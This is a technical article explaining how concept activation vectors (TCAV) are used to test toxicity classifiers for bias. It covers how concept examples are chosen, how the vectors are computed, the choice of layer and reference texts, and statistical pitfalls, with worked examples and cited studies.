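The ratings are consistent. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, which describes a later edition with 55,000 terms, Mohammad (2025) repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, whose valence scores correlated at 0.99. However, about 95% of those raters lived in the United States, and they used a broad definition of negative that included unhappiness, inferiority and sickness as well as badness.

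An adjective for someone ill or sad can therefore fall in the same band as one for someone cruel. "They are sad" can express sympathy as easily as contempt, so a classifier that reacts to it makes a worse mistake than one that reacts to "They are cruel". The average over the band doesn't show which mistake a classifier makes. Testing the negative adjectives that condemn people and those that describe misfortune as separate concepts would show this.

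### Texts written by a language model

A tester can also ask a large language model to write the examples. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect or control concepts in language models, uses 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it. For its detection tests, it adds harder texts that lack the concept but use a related word in another sense. For the concept of unkindness, such a text could include the phrase "the mean temperature".

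Generated texts vary more than templates and take less work than sorting posts by hand, but they also bring in unwanted properties. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which uses stories by two language models, warns that independently written texts for different emotions also differ in topic, register and plot. It therefore defines each concept together with an opposite. A direction for "calm" largely measures pleasantness when it is computed against a mixture of other emotions, because most of them are unpleasant. Computing it against "anxious" instead brings it closer to measuring calm.

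Another solution is to have the model write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark with 17 text concepts, uses such rewrites where a concept depends on local wording and collects separate texts where it is spread through the content. Rewrites suit sentiment in short sentences. The pairs also need checking, since a model may write about the same kind of person every time. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of a direction for age that also encodes gender because most of the old people in the examples were men.

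The template seems the best choice for a first test of sentiment, because the tester can inspect every word. Real or generated comments can then serve as a second definition of the same concept.

### A random concept and a profanity concept

Even a set of unrelated texts yields a CAV, so a score needs a baseline. Nejadgholi and colleagues built a random concept from tweets they found by searching for stop words (very common words such as "the"). This concept scored 0 for every label.

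The researchers also needed a concept the classifier was sure to react to, because a score of zero for negative sentiment would be uninformative if such a concept also scored zero. The toxicity model's developers had said it is highly sensitive to profanity because swear words are over-represented in its training data. The researchers put swear words into the "They are" template and got scores of 0.88 for toxicity, 0.89 for insult, 0.75 for obscene and 0.70 for sexual explicit.

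The profanity concept scored 0.01 for identity attack and 0 for threat, so there was no proof that the method could detect any concept for those two labels. A tester who expects negative sentiment not to affect the threat label should also test a concept that ought to affect it, such as one defined by sentences that announce violence.

The random concept is also an imperfect comparison, because tweets differ from three-word sentences in length and style. The neutral adjectives are a closer comparison because their sentences have the same form as the negative ones. They scored 0 for every label, so the template itself does not raise the logit.

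### Examples that share something else

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a set of pictures meant to define "basketball". If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the dataset, the CAV may stand for orange. Similarly, a set of negative comments mostly about crime could produce a CAV for crime, and the test would then show how the classifier treats crime reports.

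*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures how much a shared topic among the example texts can harm a concept's direction. The experiment used ten concepts and two example sets of equal size for each, one with a natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its texts from a single group of topics. The researchers added the resulting directions to a language model's internal state and scored how well its output showed the concept. For one common way of computing the direction, the score fell from 0.565 with the mixed texts to 0.306 with the skewed ones. The skewed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Subtracting the topic's part from the skewed direction raised the score to 0.583. The experiment tested steering rather than a model's sensitivity to a concept, but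 a direction that mostly represents a topic would mislead a fairness test too.

The tester can look for such contamination by taking texts that were not used to make the CAV and sorting them by their similarity to it. Kim and colleagues did this with pictures of stripes and a CAV for "CEO". The closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear suits and ties. For sentiment, the tester could sort a few thousand real comments this way and read the top fifty. If those are all about crime, the example set needs replacing.

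It also helps to choose a contrast that shares the unwanted properties. *Best of both worlds* (2021) defines gender by setting pictures of male basketball players against pictures of female ones, so that clothing and background are about the same on both sides. With text, the tester can pair each negative sentence with a positive counterpart, such as "They are cruel" with "They are kind", and average the differences between their representations:

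*v* = average of (*r*⁻ − *r*⁺)

Here *r*⁻ and *r*⁺ are the representations of the negative and the positive sentence in a pair, and *v* is the direction for negative sentiment. If a representation were the sum of a part for the template and a part for the sentiment, the template's part would cancel exactly. In a transformer the two parts interact, so the template's part cancels only approximately.

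### Same concept, different examples

Two careful people can build different example sets for the same concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how this affects CAVs, using a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts, including "ceiling" and "box", once from each of two public image collections. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078. The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other.

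Two CAVs for the same concept may both be valid even if their similarity is low, because a representation may encode the concept in several usable ways. But a classifier may be sensitive to one of these and not to another. This likely happened with text in the COVID study, where implicit anti-Asian abuse scored 0.00 for the Wikipedia classifier with examples from one dataset and 0.32 with examples from the other.

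Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the classifier's training data, which for the toxicity model means news-site comments. The tester should also set some examples aside before computing the CAV, then check whether the CAV can separate those with the concept from those without it. This check is too easy if the held-out examples come from the same source as the rest. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, stopped using a popular collection of concept pictures because probes trained on it did poorly on other images. A CAV made from "They are [word]" sentences should therefore also rank real negative comments above real positive ones. If it can't, the test applies only to the template sentences.

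### One sentence pattern

Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one grammatical construction. Using 100 adjectives doesn't add grammatical variety, because all 100 sentences have the same form.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, found that small wording changes can alter the result of a bias test. They reworded five templates from a toxicity benchmark in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for instance by changing "[NAME] is a" to "[NAME] can be described as a". They then ran both versions through a RoBERTa classifier and, for each identity term, measured the gap between its share of missed toxic sentences and the overall share. Rewording made the classifier look more biased on this measure, raising the sum of the gaps from 1.22 to 2.77, but less biased in wrongly flagging harmless sentences, where the sum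 fell from 7.69 to 5.78.

In another of their tests, a language model associated 21.74% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" in the template raised the share to 66.52%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to 6.09%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings with more models and more varied sentences.

These experiments changed the test sentences, not the examples that define a concept, so CAVs may be less fragile. The tester can check this by rebuilding the concept from a second family of templates, such as "I find them [word]" and "What [word] people they are". If a difference between groups appears with only one family, it may come from the grammar. Templates also leave out the long, rambling and sarcastic comments that moderators deal with, so it is worth labelling real comments as a third set.

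### Loaded group names

When the tester replaces "They" with the name of a group, the name may imply an opinion of that group. Nejadgholi and colleagues point to "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats", which can describe people in much the same situation but differ in how respectful they sound. They tested only "immigrants" and did not analyse how the choice of word affected their scores.

A tester can fix this by running the test with several names for each group, for example "disabled people" and "people with disabilities", and reporting the score for each name. If the scores for "migrants" and "expats" differ as much as the scores for "immigrants" and "women", the tester can't attribute the difference between immigrants and women to the groups themselves.

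## Computing a classifier's sensitivity to the concept

Once the tester has the example texts, they must make several more choices to turn the texts into a score, and a few of those choices can reverse the result.

### Stripes, aprons and ping-pong balls

In the original version of TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They ran pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of representations apart. The linear classifier draws a flat boundary through the representation space, and the CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the zebra logit rises when the representation moves slightly along the CAV.

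They applied the method to two well-known networks, GoogleNet and Inception V3. Some results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, but others were less welcome. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" depended on a concept defined by pictures of people of one race. The labels the networks had learned to predict did not include gender or race.

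The experiment with captioned photographs, in which people had to tell two models apart, also let the researchers check the TCAV scores against a known answer. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relies on the photograph should stay accurate when the captions are removed. On this test, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the photograph, and the TCAV score for the photograph was high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the photograph rose as the training captions became less reliable. These results support the method, though a photograph and its caption are much easier to separate than negative sentiment and swearing.

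Kim and colleagues' test of a medical model came closer to a fairness test, because the doctor they consulted had expectations about how much each concept should count. The model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook mild cases (level 1) for moderate ones (level 2). TCAV showed that the model's level 1 grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The doctor wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

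### From example texts to a score

Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted the procedure to RoBERTa classifiers in their COVID study and used the same version for the toxicity model. For one concept and one label, Nejadgholi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the 100 concept texts through the classifier and record each text's representation at the last layer.
2. Pick 50 of the 100 representations at random and average them. The result is one CAV. Repeat this until there are 100 CAVs.
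3. Run 1,000 random tweets through the classifier and compute the gradient of the label's logit at each tweet's representation.
4. For each tweet and each CAV, multiply the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and add the products. The total is the sensitivity.
5. For each CAV, count the share of tweets with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score. Report the average of the 100 scores.

In symbols, with *r*ⱼ for the representation of the *j*-th chosen concept text and *N* for their number (here 50), the CAV is

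*v* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *r*ⱼ

The sensitivity at an input *x* with representation *r*ₓ is

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*r*ₓ + ε*v*) − *h*(*r*ₓ)] / ε = ∇*h*(*r*ₓ) · *v*

where *h* is the head's function from a representation to the label's logit and ∇*h* is its gradient. For a set *X* of inputs,

TCAV score = (number of *x* in *X* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of *x* in *X*)

Very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for toxicity in sentences of the form "They are [word]", moderately negative ones scored 0.47, and neutral and positive ones scored 0.

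The calculation takes little compute. The gradients do not depend on the concept, so the tester computes them once for each tweet and label and reuses them for every CAV. Each sensitivity then takes 768 multiplications.

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a barely positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the TCAV magnitude, which also accounts for the size of the positive sensitivities.

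### A calculation by hand

Suppose a representation has two numbers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the head computes the toxicity logit as *h* = *r*₂² − *r*₁. Three negative sentences have the representations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). Their average, (3, 2), is the CAV.

Increasing *r*₁ lowers the logit at a rate of 1 for every input. Increasing *r*₂ changes the logit at a rate of 2*r*₂, which depends on the input. The gradient is therefore (−1, 2*r*₂). For an input with the representation (3, 1), the gradient is (−1, 2) and the sensitivity is −1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 1.

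We can check this by taking a small step from (3, 1), where the logit is 1 − 3 = −2. Adding one hundredth of the CAV, (0.03, 0.02), gives (3.03, 1.02), where the logit is 1.0404 − 3.03 = −1.9896. The logit rises by 0.0104, and dividing that by the step size of 0.01 gives a rate of 1.04, which gets closer to 1 as the step shrinks.

The table does the same for four inputs.

| Input | Representation | Gradient | Sensitivity to (3, 2) |
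|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.25) | (−1, 0.5) | −2 |
| B | (3, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| C | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| D | (3, 2) | (−1, 4) | 5 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5.

### Three ways to compute the CAV

Kim and colleagues fitted a boundary, whereas the 2022 studies averaged the concept texts. Nejadgholi and colleagues explain in a footnote to the COVID study that they changed the method because, when they tried fitting a linear classifier, the results depended so heavily on the choice of random texts that they were not reproducible. Averaging gave more stable results.

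The reason may be geometric. A representation has 768 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 250 points perfectly into two groups, even when the grouping is meaningless. A meaningful grouping usually has many such boundaries, and the one the training algorithm finds depends on its settings and on the random texts it receives.

Our small example has this problem. If we add three reference texts with the representations (2, 1), (4, 0) and (3, −1), a boundary at right angles to (1, 3) separates them perfectly from the three negative sentences, and so does one at right angles to (2, 3). At input A, where the gradient is (−1, 0.5), the sensitivity is 0.5 for the first CAV and −0.5 for the second. Walker (2024) shows the same problem in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, using artificial data in two and three dimensions. When he rotated a fitted CAV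 away from its best position, the classification error stayed low over a considerable angle, especially in three dimensions. He proposes a stricter method that finds pairs of neighbouring examples on either side of the boundary and looks for the direction most similar to the differences between them.

A third option is to subtract the average of the reference texts from the average of the concept texts. In the example, the concept texts average (3, 2) and the reference texts average (3, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2). This method needs no training, and every text contributes equally to its group's average.

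*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that several methods that look different amount to taking the difference of means. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the texts, instead of the average of the reference texts, from the average of the concept texts. When the two groups are equally large, the result is half the difference of means and points in the same direction. Ridge regression, which fits a boundary while penalising large weights, also approaches this direction as the penalty grows. A tester who wants a fitted boundary can therefore make it more stable by raising the penalty, which brings its direction close to the difference of means.

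In their 2023 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues returned to fitting boundaries, training each linear classifier on 50 concept texts and 200 random ones. Scores from that study are therefore not comparable with those from 2022, even for the same concept.

### What all texts have in common

A plain average of the concept texts includes what they share with all other texts. The average of any large set of comments is a nonzero vector, which we can call the shared part. We can think of the average of the concept texts as this shared part plus a part due to the concept.

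In the example, the shared part is (3, 0) and the concept part is (0, 2). At input B, where the gradient is (−1, 1), the logit's slope along the concept part is 0 + 2 = 2, so more of the concept raises the logit. But the slope along the shared part is −3, so the slope along the plain average is −1. The test would therefore wrongly count B as an input for which negative sentiment does not raise toxicity. With the difference of means as the CAV, the sensitivities of the four inputs are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the TCAV score rises from 0.5 to 1.

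This may explain why random concepts scored differently in the two studies. In 2022, concepts made of random tweets always scored 0. In 2023, random concepts scored 0.5 for one classifier and 0.7 for the two others. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that a score near 0.5 indicates a neutral influence and a score near 0 a mostly negative one. A direction unrelated to toxicity would slightly raise the logit for some inputs and lower it for others. For random tweets to score 0, the slope along their average must nearly always have been zero or negative.

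The shared part would have this effect if it lowers the logit. Averaging random tweets leaves little but the shared part, so nearly every random CAV would get a score of 0. When a boundary is fitted between two sets of random tweets, the shared part cancels out because both sets contain it. The boundary's direction is then arbitrary, so the score is close to 0 for some CAVs and close to 1 for others. The standard deviation of 0.4 in the 2023 study fits this account, since equal numbers of 0s and 1s would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

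A simplified head shows why the shared part should lower the logit. Suppose the head is linear, *h*(*r*) = *w* · *r* + *b*, with a fixed list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. The gradient is then *w* for every input, and the two CAVs have simple meanings:

- slope along the plain average = average logit of the concept texts − *b*
- slope along the difference of means = average logit of the concept texts − average logit of the reference texts

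If *b* is near 0, the plain average tests whether the model rates the concept texts as toxic. Random tweets are mostly harmless, so their average logit is well below 0 and they score 0. Sentences such as "They are terrible" are near or above the threshold, so they score high. A concept that raised the average logit from −7 to −3 would still score 0, even though it would make the label about 50 times as likely. The difference of means would give a slope of 4.

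RoBERTa's head is not linear, so these equations hold only roughly. With a linear head, each CAV would score either 0 or 1, but the scores for moderately negative adjectives were not all 0 or 1. Nejadgholi and colleagues do not report the slope along the shared part. Anyone with the model could measure it by averaging the representations of a few thousand unrelated comments and computing the sensitivity to that average.

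One of Nejadgholi and colleagues' own experiments fits the explanation. They mixed very negative and very positive adjectives into a single concept, which scored only 0.01 for toxicity. But adding its sentences to random tweets raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, about as much as adding the moderately negative sentences did. They conclude that TCAV can tell a coherent concept from an incoherent one. The simpler explanation is that the negative and positive parts largely cancel in the average, leaving the part they share.

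If this is right, a score of 0 from a plain average is weak evidence that a classifier ignores a concept. High scores are more trustworthy because the concept must have outweighed the shared part to produce them. In the 2022 results for sentiment without a named group, the score of 0.87 for very negative adjectives is therefore still credible, but the zeros for labels such as obscene and threat need another test.

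The problem grows when the concept texts name a group. The average of "Muslims are [negative word]" sentences contains the shared part, a part for the word "Muslims" and a part for the sentiment, and one score cannot separate them. Two differences can:

- "Muslims are [negative word]" minus "Muslims are [neutral word]" gives mainly the effect of negative sentiment for this group.
- "Muslims are [neutral word]" minus "These people are [neutral word]" gives mainly the effect of naming the group.

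The first difference tests the requirement that sentiment carry equal weight for every group, and the second tests the requirement that naming a group in a neutral sentence have no effect.

### Which inputs

Kim and colleagues used inputs from the class they were testing, such as zebra pictures for the zebra logit. Nejadgholi and colleagues used random tweets to test whether adding the concept to an arbitrary text makes the label more likely. In the COVID study, they found that the choice of inputs had little effect on the scores.

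The choice of inputs can, in principle, change the score. In the worked example, the score is 0 with only inputs A and B, and 1 with only C and D. The more nonlinear the head is, the more the gradient varies between inputs. The toxicity model was trained on news-site comments, so a tester should repeat the calculation with such comments in place of tweets, which is easy to do.

The tester could also compare groups by varying the inputs instead of the concept texts. The concept would stay "They are [word]", with comments about Muslims as one set of inputs and comments about women as another. This method can fail at the last layer, although it looks like the more direct test of whether sentiment carries equal weight. If the head were linear, the gradient would be identical for all comments, and every group would get the same score even if the model treated them very differently. The score would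 miss the difference because the earlier layers would have combined "Muslims" with "terrible" before the representation reached the head. At the last layer it is therefore safer to name the group in the concept texts, as Nejadgholi and colleagues did.

### Which layer

A tester can compute a concept activation vector (CAV) at any layer, and the result may depend on the layer. In Kim and colleagues' networks, the influence of race on the "ping-pong ball" prediction grew towards the final layer, while textures such as stripes already influenced predictions at earlier layers. The linear classifiers used to find the CAVs recognised colours well at every layer, but objects and people better at later ones.

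Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. Let *f* be the function that turns the earlier layer's representation *a* into the later one's. The CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

Adding *v*₁ at the earlier layer must then always have the same effect as adding *v*₂ at the later one. Nonlinear layers usually prevent this. For example, a common operation in neural networks replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If *v*₁ adds 1 to a number, the output rises by 1 when the number was 2 but does not change when it was −3, so no single *v*₂ can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers instead of just one.

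When it is practical to use only one layer, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Concept Gradient* choosing the latest layer whose representation still predicts the concept as well as possible. Later layers have lost information about the concept, while earlier ones contain extra information that the classifier and the concept may depend on in different ways. To find this layer, they train only the last layer of a copy of the classifier to predict the concept, then let one more layer at a time change until accuracy stops improving.

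The 2022 studies used only the last layer. It is closest to the decision, so a slope there describes how the head uses the finished representation. But a slope of zero there doesn't show that sentiment played no part earlier, for instance by changing the representation of the word "people" that later layers receive. A cautious tester would repeat the test at two or three earlier layers and treat as provisional any difference between groups that appears at only one of them.

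### Which reference texts

Every method except the plain average also requires reference texts without the concept, which determine what the CAV contrasts the concept with. To find out whether stripes matter more than other textures, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, contrasting striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. Similarly, contrasting negative sentences with neutral ones tests something different from contrasting them with profane ones.

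In a test on skin cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of reference set could substantially change a CAV's meaning. They also found entanglement. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if examples of the second also lie further along the CAV than their own counterexamples do. The measured sensitivity then includes the effects of both concepts, and the researchers judged the skin cancer results uninterpretable.

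They advise checking that concepts relate to each other as expected, for example by comparing the directions of their CAVs. For sentiment, "negative" and "very negative" should point in similar directions, and both should point away from "positive". The CAV for negative sentiment should also differ clearly from the one for profanity, or the tester can't tell which one the classifier reacts to. Using plain averages as CAVs makes this check unreliable too, because the part they share makes them all look similar. For example, if the shared part is (3, 0), the CAVs (3, 2) for a negative concept and (3, −2) for a positive one have a cosine similarity of 0.38, although their concept parts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), point in opposite directions.

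Testers can also abuse the freedom to choose a reference set. Schnoor and colleagues call the set "rather arbitrary" and designed an attack to show how far CAV-based results can be manipulated. For an image classifier, they chose in advance which classes should appear sensitive to a concept and which should not. They then used an optimisation method to find a CAV whose sensitivities had mostly the desired signs. The attack works on representations rather than real pictures, so it is a worst case, and an honest tester is unlikely to find such a CAV by accident. But a company that wants its classifier to pass could try many reference sets and publish the one that gives the most favourable result. The specification should therefore set the reference texts, the layer, the inputs and the method of computing the CAV before the test.

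### When one direction is not enough

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which Nejadgholi and colleagues list among the limitations of their 2023 study. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A classifier trained to distinguish tigers, lions, cows and zebras must separate the four animals, but it doesn't have to place the two striped animals on the same side of a flat boundary. Tigers and zebras could be at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. The assumption may also fail for text. "They are cruel" and "They are grieving" are both negative, but training a toxicity classifier separates them.

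Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close a representation *r* is to the examples with the concept, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and to the examples without it, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ:

ρ(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ κ(*r*, *p*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ κ(*r*, *q*ᵢ)

Here the function κ is large when two representations are close and small when they are far apart. The concept's region is roughly where ρ is positive. In practice, the method fits a curved boundary, which is faster to evaluate than ρ when there are many examples. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its examples that fall inside the region.

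They compared both scores with the proportion of each class that shows the concept, according to human labels. On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. However, the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR counts how many examples of a class contain the concept, which is nearly what the human labels record. TCAV measures how the output responds to more of the concept. TCAR uses no gradient, so it doesn't measure this response. For a toxicity classifier, it could show that most toxic comments lie in the region for negative sentiment, but this would be true whether or not the head used sentiment. Regions are therefore better for finding out whether a concept is encoded than for testing whether the classifier uses it fairly.

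The Concept Gradient that Bai and colleagues propose handles curved concepts and still measures use. They train a second model, *g*, to predict the concept, usually by starting from a copy of the classifier and continuing its training on concept labels. At every input, the gradient of *g* points in the direction in which the concept increases fastest, and this direction may differ from one input to the next. With *f* for the classifier's output, such as the toxicity logit, the Concept Gradient for one concept is

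CG(*x*) = ∇*g*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖²

where ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖ is the length of the concept model's gradient. The result is the change in *f* for one unit more of the concept. If *g* is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and plays the role of the CAV. The Concept Gradient then has the same sign as the TCAV sensitivity and differs only in scale.

The scale can matter when the tester compares the sizes of slopes. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is 0.1*x*₀ + *x*₁, so concept *x*₁ counts ten times as much as concept *x*₀. A hidden layer stores *x*₀ divided by 100, and a later layer reverses the division. At the hidden layer, CAVs of length 1 give slopes of 10 and 1, which puts the concepts in the wrong order, while the Concept Gradient gives the correct slopes of 0.1 and 1. The researchers found little difference between the two scales in real networks, probably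 because such extreme scaling is rare.

For several concepts at once, the division becomes a matrix operation:

CG(*x*) = ∇*g*(*x*)† ∇*f*(*x*)

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which generalises division to matrices. This version credits each concept with what the others do not explain, so its results can look odd when concepts overlap. If the output is *x*₀ + *x*₁ and the concepts are *x*₀ and *x*₀ + 0.1*x*₁, the first concept scores −9 and the second scores 10, although raising *x*₀ raises the output. Bai and colleagues found that treating each concept separately agreed better with human labels. Negative sentiment and profanity overlap similarly, so the single-concept formula seems safer for them.

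In experiments with labelled images, the Concept Gradient found more of the relevant concepts than CAVs did. Its best recall among the 30 highest-scoring candidates was 6% higher, and its average recall over all layers was 30% higher, so it also depended less on the choice of layer. For sentiment, the tester could train *g* on the valence ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon, and the result would be the change in the toxicity logit per unit of valence. However, the method needs a second neural network, which may have faults of its own. If *g* predicts sentiment poorly in comments about disabled people, the test will show a difference between groups that comes from *g* and not from the toxicity classifier, so the tester has to check the accuracy of *g* for each group first.

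## Telling a real effect from sampling noise

A TCAV score depends on which adjectives and reference texts the tester picks. Before treating a score of 0.47 as an effect, or a gap between two groups as unfair, the tester has to know how much the result would change with another, equally reasonable choice of texts.

### The usual test

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues kept the concept pictures fixed and trained the CAV typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random pictures. They then used a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, the score of a concept that raises the logit as often as it lowers it. The test divides the difference between the average and 0.5 by the average's standard error, which is roughly how far the average would move if someone repeated the study with new data.

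Nejadgholi and colleagues used no reference texts, so they varied the concept texts. For the toxicity study, they built 100 CAVs, each from 50 sentences drawn from 100, and for their COVID study, they built 1,000 CAVs, each from 5 posts drawn from 100. They compared the scores with those of a random concept in both studies. In the COVID study, they called a difference significant if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one, was below 0.001.

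The choice of comparison value can reverse the conclusion. In the COVID study, the concept of implicit anti-Asian abuse had an average score of 0.32 for the Wikipedia classifier. Compared with 0.5, that score suggests the concept lowers the abuse logit, but compared with the random concept's 0.00, it suggests the concept raises it. The random concept is the better comparison for plain averages, because features shared by all texts can push scores far below 0.5.

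### A thousand CAVs from a hundred texts

A t-test computes the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the observations by the square root of their number. This is correct only if the observations are independent, and 1,000 CAVs made from the same 100 sentences aren't independent. If each CAV averages 50 of the 100 sentences, two CAVs share 25 sentences on average. Drawing more CAVs reuses the same 100 sentences, so it can't show how much the result would change with a different 100.

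The size of the error is easy to work out for the sensitivity at a single input, which is the average of the slopes along the individual concept texts' representations. Call these slopes the texts' contributions, and let σ² be their variance across all the texts the tester might have picked. With *n* texts, *m* of them in each CAV and *P* CAVs, the variance of the average sensitivity is

σ²/*n* + (1/*P*)(σ²/*m* − σ²/*n*)

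The t-test accounts for only the second term, which shrinks as *P* grows. The first term depends on the number of texts, so running the program longer does not change it.

| Design | Standard error in the t-test | Actual standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CAVs of 50 texts (toxicity study) | 0.010σ | 0.100σ | 10 |
| 1,000 CAVs of 5 texts (COVID study) | 0.014σ | 0.101σ | 7 |
| 100,000 CAVs of 5 texts | 0.0014σ | 0.100σ | 73 |

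A tester could therefore make almost any difference significant by leaving the program running overnight.

When each CAV uses exactly half of the texts, the formula implies that the standard deviation across the CAVs is about equal to the actual standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of CAVs would therefore understate the error. This allows a rough check of the toxicity study, although TCAV scores count signs and follow the formula only approximately. Very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for toxicity with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is far from 0. Moderately negative adjectives scored 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.26. An ordinary t-test would put that score 18 standard errors above 0, but the actual figure is closer to 1.8, so a different hundred adjectives might well have given a much lower score.

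The significance marks in the COVID study don't match the results of an ordinary t-test on all 1,000 scores. A score of 0.59 is marked as significant at 47 nominal standard errors above 0, but a score of 0.21 is unmarked at 55.

Kim and colleagues' version avoids this problem if every batch of random pictures is new. But all 500 runs use the same concept pictures, so a significant result shows only that other random pictures would have led to the same conclusion. It doesn't show whether other pictures of stripes would have done so.

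### Inputs that keep changing sign

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much the random reference texts contribute to the noise. They held the concept texts fixed and let the number of reference texts, *N*, grow. The variance of a CAV computed as a difference of means falls as 1/*N*, because the average of *N* independent texts has 1/*N* of the variance of a single text. They proved that the variance of fitted CAVs also falls as 1/*N* once *N* is large, and so does the variance of the sensitivity at any one input.

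The variance of a class's TCAV score may stop falling at some level above zero, even as the CAVs become more precise. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is 0.02. If the standard error is 0.05, about 34% of CAVs give the input a negative sensitivity, and if it is 0.01, only 2% do. But an input whose true sensitivity is exactly 0 gets a positive sign half of the time, however precise the CAV is. The variance stops falling when a class has many inputs with sensitivities at or near zero, which Wenkmann and Garreau call borderline points.

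Borderline inputs also tend to change sign together because they share the CAV. With a nearly linear head, the score then jumps between values near 0 and 1. This seems to have happened in the COVID study, where the average score was 0.32 and the standard deviation was close to 0.47, which is what it would be if every score were 0 or 1.

Wenkmann and Garreau ran their text experiments on IMDB film reviews, with concepts defined by positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They examined a BERT sentiment classifier at layers 2 and 4, and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, at layers 6 and 12. For each *N* from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs with different reference texts, and they repeated this procedure ten times. The CAVs of both models became more stable as *N* grew. For BERT, the researchers fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, which give the following values at layer 4.

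| How the CAV is computed | CAV variance, *N* = 10 | CAV variance, *N* = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, *N* = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The first two methods fit a boundary between concept and reference texts. If variance falls as 1/*N*, using 30 times as many reference texts should make it 30 times smaller. Only the difference of means shows this drop. It is also the only method whose TCAV score becomes stable, and the same is true at layer 2. The theorem describes what happens when *N* is very large, and 300 texts may be too few for it to apply to the fitted boundaries. Some of the remaining noise in their TCAV scores probably comes from directions that still vary with the choice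 of reference texts, rather than from borderline inputs.

For a stable CAV, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many reference texts as possible. They cite a finding that this method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the reference texts among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, since the variance of an average over *s* independent runs falls as 1/*s*.

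### Replacing the sign with a probability

Schnoor and colleagues blame the count of signs itself, which jumps by a full point when a sensitivity crosses zero. In their method, α-TCAV, each input instead contributes

Φ(α*S*)

where *S* is the input's sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α brings back the ordinary count, and an α near 0 gives every input a score of about one half.

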